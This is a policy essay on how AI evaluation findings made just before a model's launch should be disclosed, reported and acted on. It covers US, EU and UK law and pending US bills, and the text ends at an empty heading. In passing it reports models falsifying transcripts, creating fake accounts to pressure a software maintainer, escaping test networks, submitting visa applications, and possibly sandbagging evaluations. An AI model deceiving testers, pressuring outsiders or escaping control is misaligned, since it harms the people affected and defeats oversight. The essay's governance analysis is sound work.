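Telling a company what a competitor's unreleased model can do may lead it to rush its own launch, and competitors that exchange launch plans directly may also break competition law. The testing body can avoid most of this by passing on the technique without naming the developer. Only a few companies build such models, so this gives limited anonymity, but rivals would at least have to guess whose model it was.

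### Early customers

The government now influences who these customers are. In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before an American model's launch. By July, according to the CNBC report, the administration was dictating which companies got early access to the latest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves, but a White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve private companies' releases.

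An early customer may be the first to be harmed by a flaw. A bank trying out an agent with a flaw like the one CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent would need to switch the agent off the same day. It would need to know which feature was unsafe, but not how the attack worked. Customers who use the model for defensive work need more detail after a capability finding, so they can look for the same weaknesses in their own networks.

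Early notice also has commercial value, because a customer that knows a launch will be delayed could use that knowledge to trade shares or gain an advantage over competitors. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse is available to those left out. These questions matter for warnings too, because a small water company is unlikely to be a trusted partner but may be easier to attack than a bank. CISA should therefore warn the organisations at risk whether or not they have access to the model.

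### The developer's staff and board

The engineers repairing a safeguard need the jailbreak itself, while employees who only use the model at work need to know about any new limits on it. Restricting information by nationality could make the repair harder. The June order explicitly covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it could have excluded some of the people the company needed to fix the problem.

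The board of directors matters because it can overrule managers who want to keep a launch date. Under an accord between the White House and the industry, company boards will independently review reports from outside auditors, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The accord is nonbinding. At a December 3 meeting, its six signatories agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also set January dates for board reviews.

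Board reviews of audit reports could reveal a pattern of ignored warnings, but they will probably be too slow for a finding made twelve days before launch. Whenever a finding might justify a delay, the developer's named contact should send directors a one-page notice within a day. The notice can leave out technical detail that would help an attacker.

### What staff may tell an outside evaluator

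Testers also depend on what the developer's employees feel free to tell them. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI did not say what the information was.

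The researchers replied on October 8 in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak wrote separately that the company told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job and he got no further explanation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) also reports the letter's account of Balesni, who was working across companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

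On October 9 OpenAI accused the safety researchers it had fired of a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers warned that OpenAI's communications about the case had made former colleagues afraid to speak, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Both could be partly true, since someone can break an information policy while honestly trying to do their job. But the case could easily affect government testing, because an engineer who thinks they might be fired for answering CAISI frankly will give a narrow answer.

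The testing agreement should name the employees who deal with the testers and let them answer any question about the model under test. It should also list the few subjects they need permission to discuss, such as the designs of future models. If the company later thinks an employee said too much, someone outside that employee's management chain should review the case before the company acts.

### Whistleblower protection

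California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects some of these employees from retaliation if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may take their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

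CAISI is part of the federal government, so it probably counts as a federal authority. An employee who told CAISI that the company was hiding such a danger would have a good claim to protection. AISI and METR are not on the list, so SB 53 would not protect the same employee for telling either of them. The law also would not clearly protect a routine technical conversation, because the information has to concern a legal violation or a catastrophic risk.

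The law also requires employers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and to tell employees about their rights, according to the law firm ZwillGen. In Europe, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. Someone who reports a dangerous test result that breaks no rule would not obviously be covered.

### What the reporting laws cover

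Laws on AI incidents require developers to tell the authorities when something has gone badly wrong. A test result alone rarely triggers them.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Does a test result trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
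| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Much the same as California |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the Act, or 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm | No, unless the test causes serious harm |
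| US task force instruction of October 2026 | The White House task force | Immediate repair | Yes for control findings, apparently not for others |

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", set out in a bill analysis by the California State Assembly:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
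- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that takes over a simulated network has harmed nobody, so the developer does not have to report the takeover. The same is true of a jailbreak found in testing, however serious.

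Deception is the only category that doesn't require actual harm, but the behaviour must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Excluding such evaluations makes sense, because a developer that tests whether a model will lie shouldn't have to send the state a report every time the model lies.

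It also doesn't cover every evaluation. OpenAI designed its July evaluation to measure hacking skill, and METR found that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. If those falsifications had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it had designed the test to elicit them.

A larger gap in the wording is that it covers only deception of the developer. AISI's testers found that Mythos 5 had created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, but the definition excludes this because the maintainer was an outsider. It would also exclude a model that deliberately underperformed to fool AISI, unless the model was deceiving its developer too.

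Some test results reach the state more slowly. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do so every three months, even if no incident has occurred, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Counsel Stack's text of the law describes a confidential channel for these summaries. A capability finding made during testing might well belong in a summary, but the finding could be three months old by the time it arrived.

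The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the report summarises the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. This gives the public some information, but usually too late for anyone to prepare.

New York's law uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and an encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, lists very similar kinds of incident. The biggest difference is that the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, requires most reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. If a reportable incident happened twelve days before a launch, the report would be due in New York more than a week before the launch, but in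 California not until three days after it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that the new office can make rules, so the office could clarify which evaluations the deception exclusion covers.

### Europe's duty and the federal instruction

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Act defines these by their consequences, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Under the voluntary code of practice, the initial report is due within two days for serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

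A test could therefore trigger the code's deadlines if an agent escaped and broke into another company. The Act is less certain to apply, because Article 2 generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the AI Office doesn't have to wait for an incident to see a test result because, as RUSI points out, it has published statutory powers to request information and documents and to evaluate models itself.

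The American federal government imposed no comparable reporting duty until October 9, when a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. It acted after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, which included one in May as well as the 19 in August. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the department processed none of the applications and found no compromise of its systems.

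The task force described reporting as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the obligation applies to any "rogue behavior" involving a company's products. It evidently covers control findings made during testing, since a model under test prompted the instruction. SB 53 would probably not have covered the visa applications, because they injured nobody and involved no deception of Anthropic to evade its controls.

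None of these rules clearly requires an urgent report that a model has gained a dangerous capability. An AI law could fill that gap by following drug regulation, whose 15-day reporting rule covers findings that suggest a risk as well as actual harm. The law could require a report within 72 hours whenever a test result meets a written stop criterion. Until a law requires such a report, the testing agreement has to require it.

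### Secrecy and disclosure

One argument for secrecy is that attackers can use a jailbreak if they have a detailed description of it, and even a vague description shows them where to look. If a testing body announced that a model had found a way into a particular make of industrial controller, people would immediately start looking for the flaw. Some testing methods are classified because they reveal how intelligence agencies attack networks or what they know about other countries' weapons. Developers may also share less if they expect every awkward result to become public.

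But secrecy keeps defenders from preparing for the danger and other developers from learning from the failure. It also makes it hard to hold anyone to account. If the government delays a launch, the public can't tell whether it was preventing an attack, protecting a favoured company or making a mistake. If the developer goes ahead, the public can't judge whether it ignored a serious warning. RUSI argues that without shared standards each company negotiates access alone, which makes it easier for governments to shape what the companies offer. That seems plausible after the events of June.

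A rough calculation can help decide whom to warn. Suppose a jailbreak could help attackers hit 100 infrastructure companies, and attackers have a 10% chance of finding it in the next month if nobody mentions it. Their attacks would succeed against 60 of the companies if they were unprepared, but only 20 if they were prepared. If nobody is warned, the expected number of successful attacks is six. A public warning that raises the chance of discovery to 25% reduces that number to five. A private warning to the companies, with some leaks, might raise the chance to only 12%, which reduces the number to 2.4.

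The figures are made up, and the result depends on them. If a public warning raised the chance of discovery above 30%, it would do more harm than silence. If the companies had no way to protect themselves, any warning would only help attackers. But private warnings work well under a wide range of assumptions, because they give defenders most of the benefit without alerting everyone else.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. The argument about attackers applies mainly to technical details, while accountability mostly requires the public to know that a serious finding exists, how bad it is and what the developer did about it. The hardest cases are those where the capability's existence is itself sensitive. A testing body could reasonably keep such a finding from the public for a while, provided it tells the organisations at risk and sets a date to reconsider.

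### Redacted and delayed summaries

In 2025, the public learned about CAISI's findings only after OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed the flaws, when NIST directed readers to the companies' blog posts. Waiting kept the details secret until they were less useful to attackers, but relying on the companies' posts let them choose what to emphasise. CAISI and AISI published a preliminary assessment of China's Kimi K3 themselves. They should do the same for models from American and British developers, with the developer's response attached.

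Another option is a yearly report that combines many incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymised totals in 2027, and New York's new office will also issue annual reports. These should help researchers see which failures are becoming more common, but they won't help anyone prepare for a particular attack.

Information about the jailbreak that testers found on the ninth day of a three-week evaluation might go out on the following schedule, counted from the discovery.

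| Recipient | When | What they receive | What stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Day 1, after a second person confirms the result | The kinds of industrial software at risk and the severity scores | The prompt and the attack code |
| The developer's board | Day 1 | The hazard, the planned fix and whether the launch date is at risk | Technical details |
| The allied testing body | Day 2 | The jailbreak and instructions for repeating the test | Trade secrets about the model's design |
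| Infrastructure companies | Day 3, through CISA | Protective steps and how urgent they are | The model's name and the technique |
| Other developers | Day 7, once the temporary filter is working | Enough about the technique to test their own models | The developer's name and launch date |
| The public | At launch, or after 90 days if there is no launch | The kind of harm, its severity, the fix and the retest result | The prompt, transcripts and classified methods |

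Early customers should hear about the jailbreak on day 1 if it works on a version they already have. CISA may also have to move faster. If someone posts the jailbreak on a public forum on day 2, little reason remains to keep the technique from infrastructure companies or other developers.

The developer should be able to remove trade secrets from the public summary, and the agencies should be able to remove classified methods, but neither should be able to hide that a serious finding exists or whether the developer fixed the problem. If officials decide that even those facts are too dangerous to publish, they should have to review the decision every three months. The twelve months that Britain allows between reviews of software flaws it keeps secret would be too long, because other models may gain the same capability sooner.

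## Deciding about release and who can order a stop

Once the developer and the relevant agencies know about a serious finding, the developer still decides in most cases what happens to the launch. The European Commission now has the legal power to restrict or recall a model, the US government has used export law to similar effect, and the British government can do little except advise. None of these arrangements works very well when a bad result comes twelve days before launch.

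### The options, from mildest to strongest

A developer has more choices than launching the model or cancelling it.

| Option | What changes | Findings it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with added safeguards | Everyone gets the model, with a stricter filter, closer monitoring or a feature switched off | A jailbreak that the developer has fixed and the testers have rechecked | Someone may find another jailbreak |
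| Release to vetted users | Only organisations the developer has checked get access | A cyber capability that defenders can use to find their own flaws | Small organisations miss out, and attackers may steal an account |
| Delay | Nobody outside gets the model until a set date or condition | A serious finding that testers are still checking, or one with no fix yet | The developer's own staff may go on using the model |
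| Withdrawal | The developer cuts off people who already have access | A serious flaw in a public model that no quick fix will close | Customers' services stop working |
| Limits on internal use | The developer restricts or stops its own staff and agents from running the model | A control finding, or a capability so dangerous that a theft of the weights would be a disaster | Repairs and safety research may need the model |

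Vetted release works best for cyber capabilities. A bank that gets the model a month early can use it to find and patch holes in its own network. A month's head start on a new way to make a pathogen helps defenders much less, because vaccines take far longer to develop than software patches. After a biological finding, the developer should usually delay release until its safeguards have passed a retest.

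Limits on internal use are the strongest option because they interrupt the developer's own research, but sometimes no other option addresses the danger. Delaying a launch, for example, does not stop an agent from breaking out of its test network, because the agent is already running on the developer's computers. OpenAI accepted limits on internal use in August 2026, when it paused some of its internal work on Astra.

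Several of these options could apply to the industrial software jailbreak from the earlier example. If the new filter passes its retest before launch, the developer can release on time. If it doesn't, the developer could launch with the affected feature switched off, or give the model only to vetted users until the filter is ready. A full delay makes sense if the jailbreak also works for other kinds of attack, since switching off one feature would then achieve little.

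### Why published weights need the strictest check

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can't vet users, withdraw access or keep a filter in place. Starting from this loss of control, Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

A mistaken release does harm for much longer if the developer publishes the model's weights than if it hosts the model. A developer might need ten days to notice that criminals are misusing a hosted model and withdraw it. If it had published the weights, the extra danger would last until other downloadable models caught up, which might take six months.

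Testers should judge a model meant for publication by its results with the safeguards off, since users can remove them. They should also leave a margin, because users will keep improving a published model with better tools and further training. A model that completes a simulated attack in 25% of attempts is uncomfortably close to a limit of 30%.

Published weights are useful, particularly to researchers and small companies that want to inspect a model or run it privately. A strict check need not rule out publishing them. If the best downloadable model already does as well as the new one on the dangerous tasks, publishing the new one adds little risk. If the new model does much better, the developer can offer it as a hosted service first and decide about the weights after testing is complete.

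### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act has the clearest powers over general-purpose models. The Commission exercises them through its AI Office, in four steps.

1. Article 90 lets a panel of independent scientific experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.
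2. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess whether they are complying.
3. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if those documents are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model, including its source code.
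4. Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting information, access or corrective measures. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The Act calls the measures in Article 93 requests, but a company that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

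The Commission may be able to order a rapid recall without completing every step. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk, but it doesn't clearly require one before a recall. A company would probably challenge a rapid recall in court.

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of the Commission restricting or recalling a model under Article 93.

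The procedure may also be too slow for a finding just before launch. The Act takes its procedural rights from EU product safety law, which normally gives a company at least ten working days (two weeks) to respond before a measure takes effect. The developer in the example has twelve days before launch. The Commission can act first and hear the company afterwards in urgent cases. It is less clear whether the Commission can stop a launch at all, since the Act is mainly about models already on the EU market.

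### The export control letter as a legal instrument

The United States has no equivalent statute. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department instead sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which the department can use to require one company to get a licence for particular exports without publishing a rule for the whole industry. Under this letter, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

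Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

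Both grounds are open to serious objections. The law covers "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify any such item. An earlier rule on AI exports had covered model weights, but this was apparently the first time the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology.

The department also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export, even though the user never receives the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the opposite position on software that customers use remotely. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department doesn't already have that power.

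The facts better support the military intelligence ground, because the models' reported hacking abilities would interest foreign spies. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the letter required a licence for every foreigner on the same terms, regardless of nationality or occupation.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's statutory authority. That argument matters because the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from most of the rules for judicial review of federal agencies. A challenger has to show that the department had no power to act or that it violated the Constitution, which is much harder than showing that a decision was unreasonable.

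Even if the letter was lawful, export control is a poor way to deal with a dangerous finding. It regulates who receives a technology, and a jailbreak is just as dangerous when an American criminal uses it. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have complied with the letter by cutting off foreigners while leaving the models available to every American citizen. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a control based on technical characteristics, using a temporary category in its export list. Other developers would then at least know which capabilities worry the government.

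### What Britain can order

AISI can only advise, and the British government appears to have no statute that lets it hold back a model because of a test result.

The UK government's other powers are a poor substitute for the power to stop a release. Under the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can fine some online services and ask a court to restrict access to them, but the act is about illegal content and protecting children. Ministers could try to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious harm. Those regulations expire after 30 days, and Parliament has to approve them within seven days of receiving them. Ministers would find it difficult to justify using the act against a model that had not yet launched and had harmed nobody.

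Britain's practical influence comes from the quality of AISI's work and from developers' wish to sell to the government. That is often enough to get a jailbreak fixed, but probably not to stop a major launch, especially if the developer can decline to submit its next model.

### What the American bills would do after a bad result

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gap, but none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. A fourth, the AI Kill Switch Act, comes from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes its terms.

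| Proposal | Who examines the model | What happens after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers, licensed by the government | The developer proposes corrective action. If the risk is imminent and catastrophic, the commerce secretary can suspend or restrict the model. |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The government can refuse the approval that a developer needs for release. |
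| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous. |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The bill focuses on emergencies | The Department of Homeland Security can order anything from reduced capabilities to a complete shutdown. |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in a House committee. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte formally joining her. The July text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) gives the largest developers' verifiers two ways to respond to a bad result.

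Suppose a verifier finds a serious problem twelve days before launch but doesn't think a catastrophe is imminent. It has seven days to send a report to the government and the developer, and the developer has seven more to describe its response. That reply could arrive two days after the launch, and the bill doesn't require the developer to wait.

If the verifier decides the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does. The secretary can then stop all or part of the model's development, release or internal use. An order can allow access for some users or depend on particular safeguards, so it could impose any of the five options in the earlier table. It also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, which makes it harder to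 evade. Violations can cost $10 million a day.

These provisions are well drafted, but the gap between the two routes is large. An unexpected takeover of a simulated power company might justify a month's delay without proving that a catastrophe is imminent. The verifier would then have to exaggerate the danger or let the launch go ahead. The bill could avoid this by allowing a short pause whenever a result meets a stop criterion agreed before the test. It should also let government testers trigger that pause, because the 72-hour duty applies only to private verifiers. CAISI could presumably take a result to the secretary informally, as both are in the same department.

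Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The act would handle this case better because a developer couldn't launch without approval, but a slow or understaffed regulator would also delay harmless models.

A framework that appears to be OpenAI's takes the opposite approach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but couldn't block it, and that the developer could launch if CAISI missed its deadline. Slow testing would then put the public at risk, whereas under the MONITOR Act it would burden the developer. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should have to wait until testing is finished. For a hosted model, a reasonable compromise is to let the developer release it to vetted users while testing continues.

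The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to the government testing that already exists. Evaluators working inside a company could hear about a problem on the first day and test the model before the company's staff began using it. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the emergency power to stop a model would apply to models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The commerce secretary would get this power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. Until then, the secretary could stop a model, but the safety standards for judging it might not be in force.

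The Kill Switch Act is most useful for control findings. Developers would have to keep the technical means to cut off users, suspend a model or shut it down, and preserve the weights and records for investigators. Those duties would have helped in July 2026, when OpenAI took days to find every running copy of the models involved. But the bill generally covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems, so it might miss a well-funded newcomer that hasn't launched a product or a developer that gives its weights away.

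### Is the American system already licensing?

The administration says developers take part voluntarily. The June executive order says it creates no licensing requirement, and a White House official said in July that the White House did not approve private companies' releases.

Critics say the government's actions contradict this. The Center for American Progress points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that Commerce restricted Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In July the administration gave it "the green light" for a wider release, according to Axios. The think tank argues that these steps together amount to a licence, though no single one does.

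It warns particularly of abuse, such as a president secretly letting one party's national committee use a new model before an election while excluding the other's, or holding back a company's model while allowing a competitor's. These examples are hypothetical, but the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. In February the Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military use of Claude. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the label unconstitutional. Allies of the administration deny that this dispute had anything to do with the export controls.

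Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, makes a more practical criticism. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he calls the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and complains that nobody knows its requirements. He says even the administration doesn't seem to know what safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

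Ball had earlier proposed a different system, in which private bodies licensed by the government would set safety standards and certify developers that chose to join. Those developers would get some protection from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers resemble these bodies, except that the largest developers would have to use them. The main advantage is that specialists could update the standards faster than Congress could. But a certifier competing for customers has a reason to be lenient, and protection from lawsuits gives developers less reason to be careful.

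Developers have mostly cooperated while asking for a clearer process. OpenAI described the limited launch of GPT-5.6 as a "short-term step" and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's request "bad news".

The critics are largely right about how the system works. A developer that has watched the government shut down a competitor's model can't treat the government's next request as optional. The government has much of the control it would have under licensing, but companies have few of the protections that a formal licence would bring, such as published criteria, a decision they could challenge and some assurance that they could go ahead once they had complied.

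The government's informal approach has a reasonable defence, though it was much stronger in June than it is in December. In June the government was facing a new kind of capability, and any standard it published that week would have been a guess. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to consider a power to restrict models temporarily, with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. So the two sides disagree more about whether the government should need a law to stop a model than about whether it should ever stop one.

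### Developer, testing body or regulator

The strongest argument for leaving the decision with the developer is that it knows the model best and can act within hours. It can also choose a narrow response, such as switching off one feature, whereas an official might stop the whole launch.

The developer gets most of the benefit of launching on time and bears only some of the harm. Suppose that launching now instead of next month is worth $100 million to the company but adds a 5% chance of an attack that would do $5 billion in damage. The expected harm is $250 million, so the company should wait. But if it expected courts to make it pay for only a fifth of the damage, its expected cost would be $50 million, and it would expect to profit by launching.

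Stricter liability would narrow that difference. The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which should make them more careful after a control finding. The draft might not cover a criminal who deliberately uses a jailbreak. Liability also can't deter a company from causing more damage than it could pay for. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes a related objection to the FRONTIER Act, which leaves developers to weigh a risky model's benefits against its dangers before the government steps in.

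AISI's testers have the evidence and no sales to protect, but if they could block a launch, engineers would have a strong reason to tell them as little as possible. The testers may also find it hard to judge their own result fairly after spending three weeks producing it. In medicine, a monitoring committee advises and a separate regulator can impose a hold.

Licensed private verifiers are another possibility. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends them by arguing that adequate tests don't exist yet and somebody has to develop the science quickly. That is a good reason for several organisations to work on tests, but not for a private company to judge the results. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers also choose their verifiers, so a strict one might lose business. The bill at least leaves the decision to stop a model with the government.

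A separate regulator could weigh the testers' evidence against the developer's reply and answer to a court for its decision. It would need enough technical staff to understand both, and some distance from politics, which the American proposals don't clearly provide. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, must consult the new under secretary for AI security but makes the final decision. The Brennan Center notes that the investor David Sacks, after leaving his White House job, reportedly helped cut the testing window in the June order from 90 days to 30. Someone with similar access could press for a favoured company's model to go ahead.

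The most workable division seems to be that developers choose among the milder options, testers send a regulator any result that meets a written stop criterion, and the regulator can order a short delay. The regulator should have to explain publicly if it rejects the testers' advice. A developer should need the testers' agreement to publish a model's weights, or the regulator's if the testers refuse, because publication can't be undone.

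### Free speech limits

An American law that stops a release may face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest case is from the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption software. A district court ruled that software could be speech, but the case never produced a binding precedent on appeal. Courts have since considered how much a program expresses ideas and how much it simply makes a machine work.

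Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. This seems plausible because people read algorithms to understand ideas, but almost nobody reads the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends including free speech protections in any licensing law either way. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow path for federal regulation of open-weight models. The strictest check may therefore be hardest to defend in court when it applies to open-weight models, where it is most needed.

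Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold an approval system for models as an administrative restraint if it has proper safeguards. They think a ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. For testers, this means that holding back a model is legally safer than stopping a researcher from publishing a paper about how it works.

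Mark and Scher also argue that Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts are reluctant to let agencies claim major powers from old or vague statutes. The June letter is vulnerable to legal challenge on these grounds because it applies export regulations to a kind of product their drafters never considered.

### Notice, reply, review and expiry

In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set three requirements for a system that licenses speech. The government may delay publication only briefly before a court reviews the decision, the review must be prompt, and the government must justify the restriction. These are sensible rules for AI releases even if model weights turn out not to be speech.

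The FRONTIER Act's July text meets some of them. The secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. If the danger is too urgent for that, the secretary has to explain why in writing and offer the chance promptly afterwards. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, which must produce a decision within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government has to share all the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order.

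Judicial review is the bill's weak point. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. Courts can hear constitutional challenges to the law itself during that time, but they can't review the order until the secretary issues a final one. If the secretary lets the provisional order lapse, the developer may never get a court to consider whether the evidence justified it. The company could lose six weeks because of a mistaken test. A better rule would let a judge examine the evidence privately within about a week, while the order stays in force.

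Final orders last 90 days, and the secretary can renew one only by making a new finding based on current facts. The developer can ask for an order to end early and must get an answer within 14 days. The federal district court in Washington hears challenges on an expedited schedule, but it can overturn an order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, but provisional orders go only to Congress, so the public might not learn for weeks why a launch had stopped.

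The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This should prevent the government from avoiding hearings by sending another export control letter. But an official could give a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign spies, and argue that this rule doesn't apply. The developer would then have to persuade a court that the catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive.

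Expiry dates are worth having even when an order is plainly justified. A restriction that made sense in January may achieve little by June, once other developers have caught up. An expiry date makes the government check whether the order is still useful, instead of leaving the developer to persuade officials to lift it. Those officials may worry more about being blamed for an attack than about keeping a useful model off the market.

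## Ending a hold: three cases from 2026

An expiry date forces officials to review a hold, but a good hold usually ends earlier, because someone has dealt with the danger that justified it. Three cases from 2026 are public enough to compare. The US government shut down two of Anthropic's models in June and asked OpenAI to limit one of its models later that month, and OpenAI shelved one of its own models in September. As far as outsiders know, none of these cases began with a government test that found a hazard midway, so they are better evidence about how to run a hold than how to run an evaluation.

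### What should end a hold

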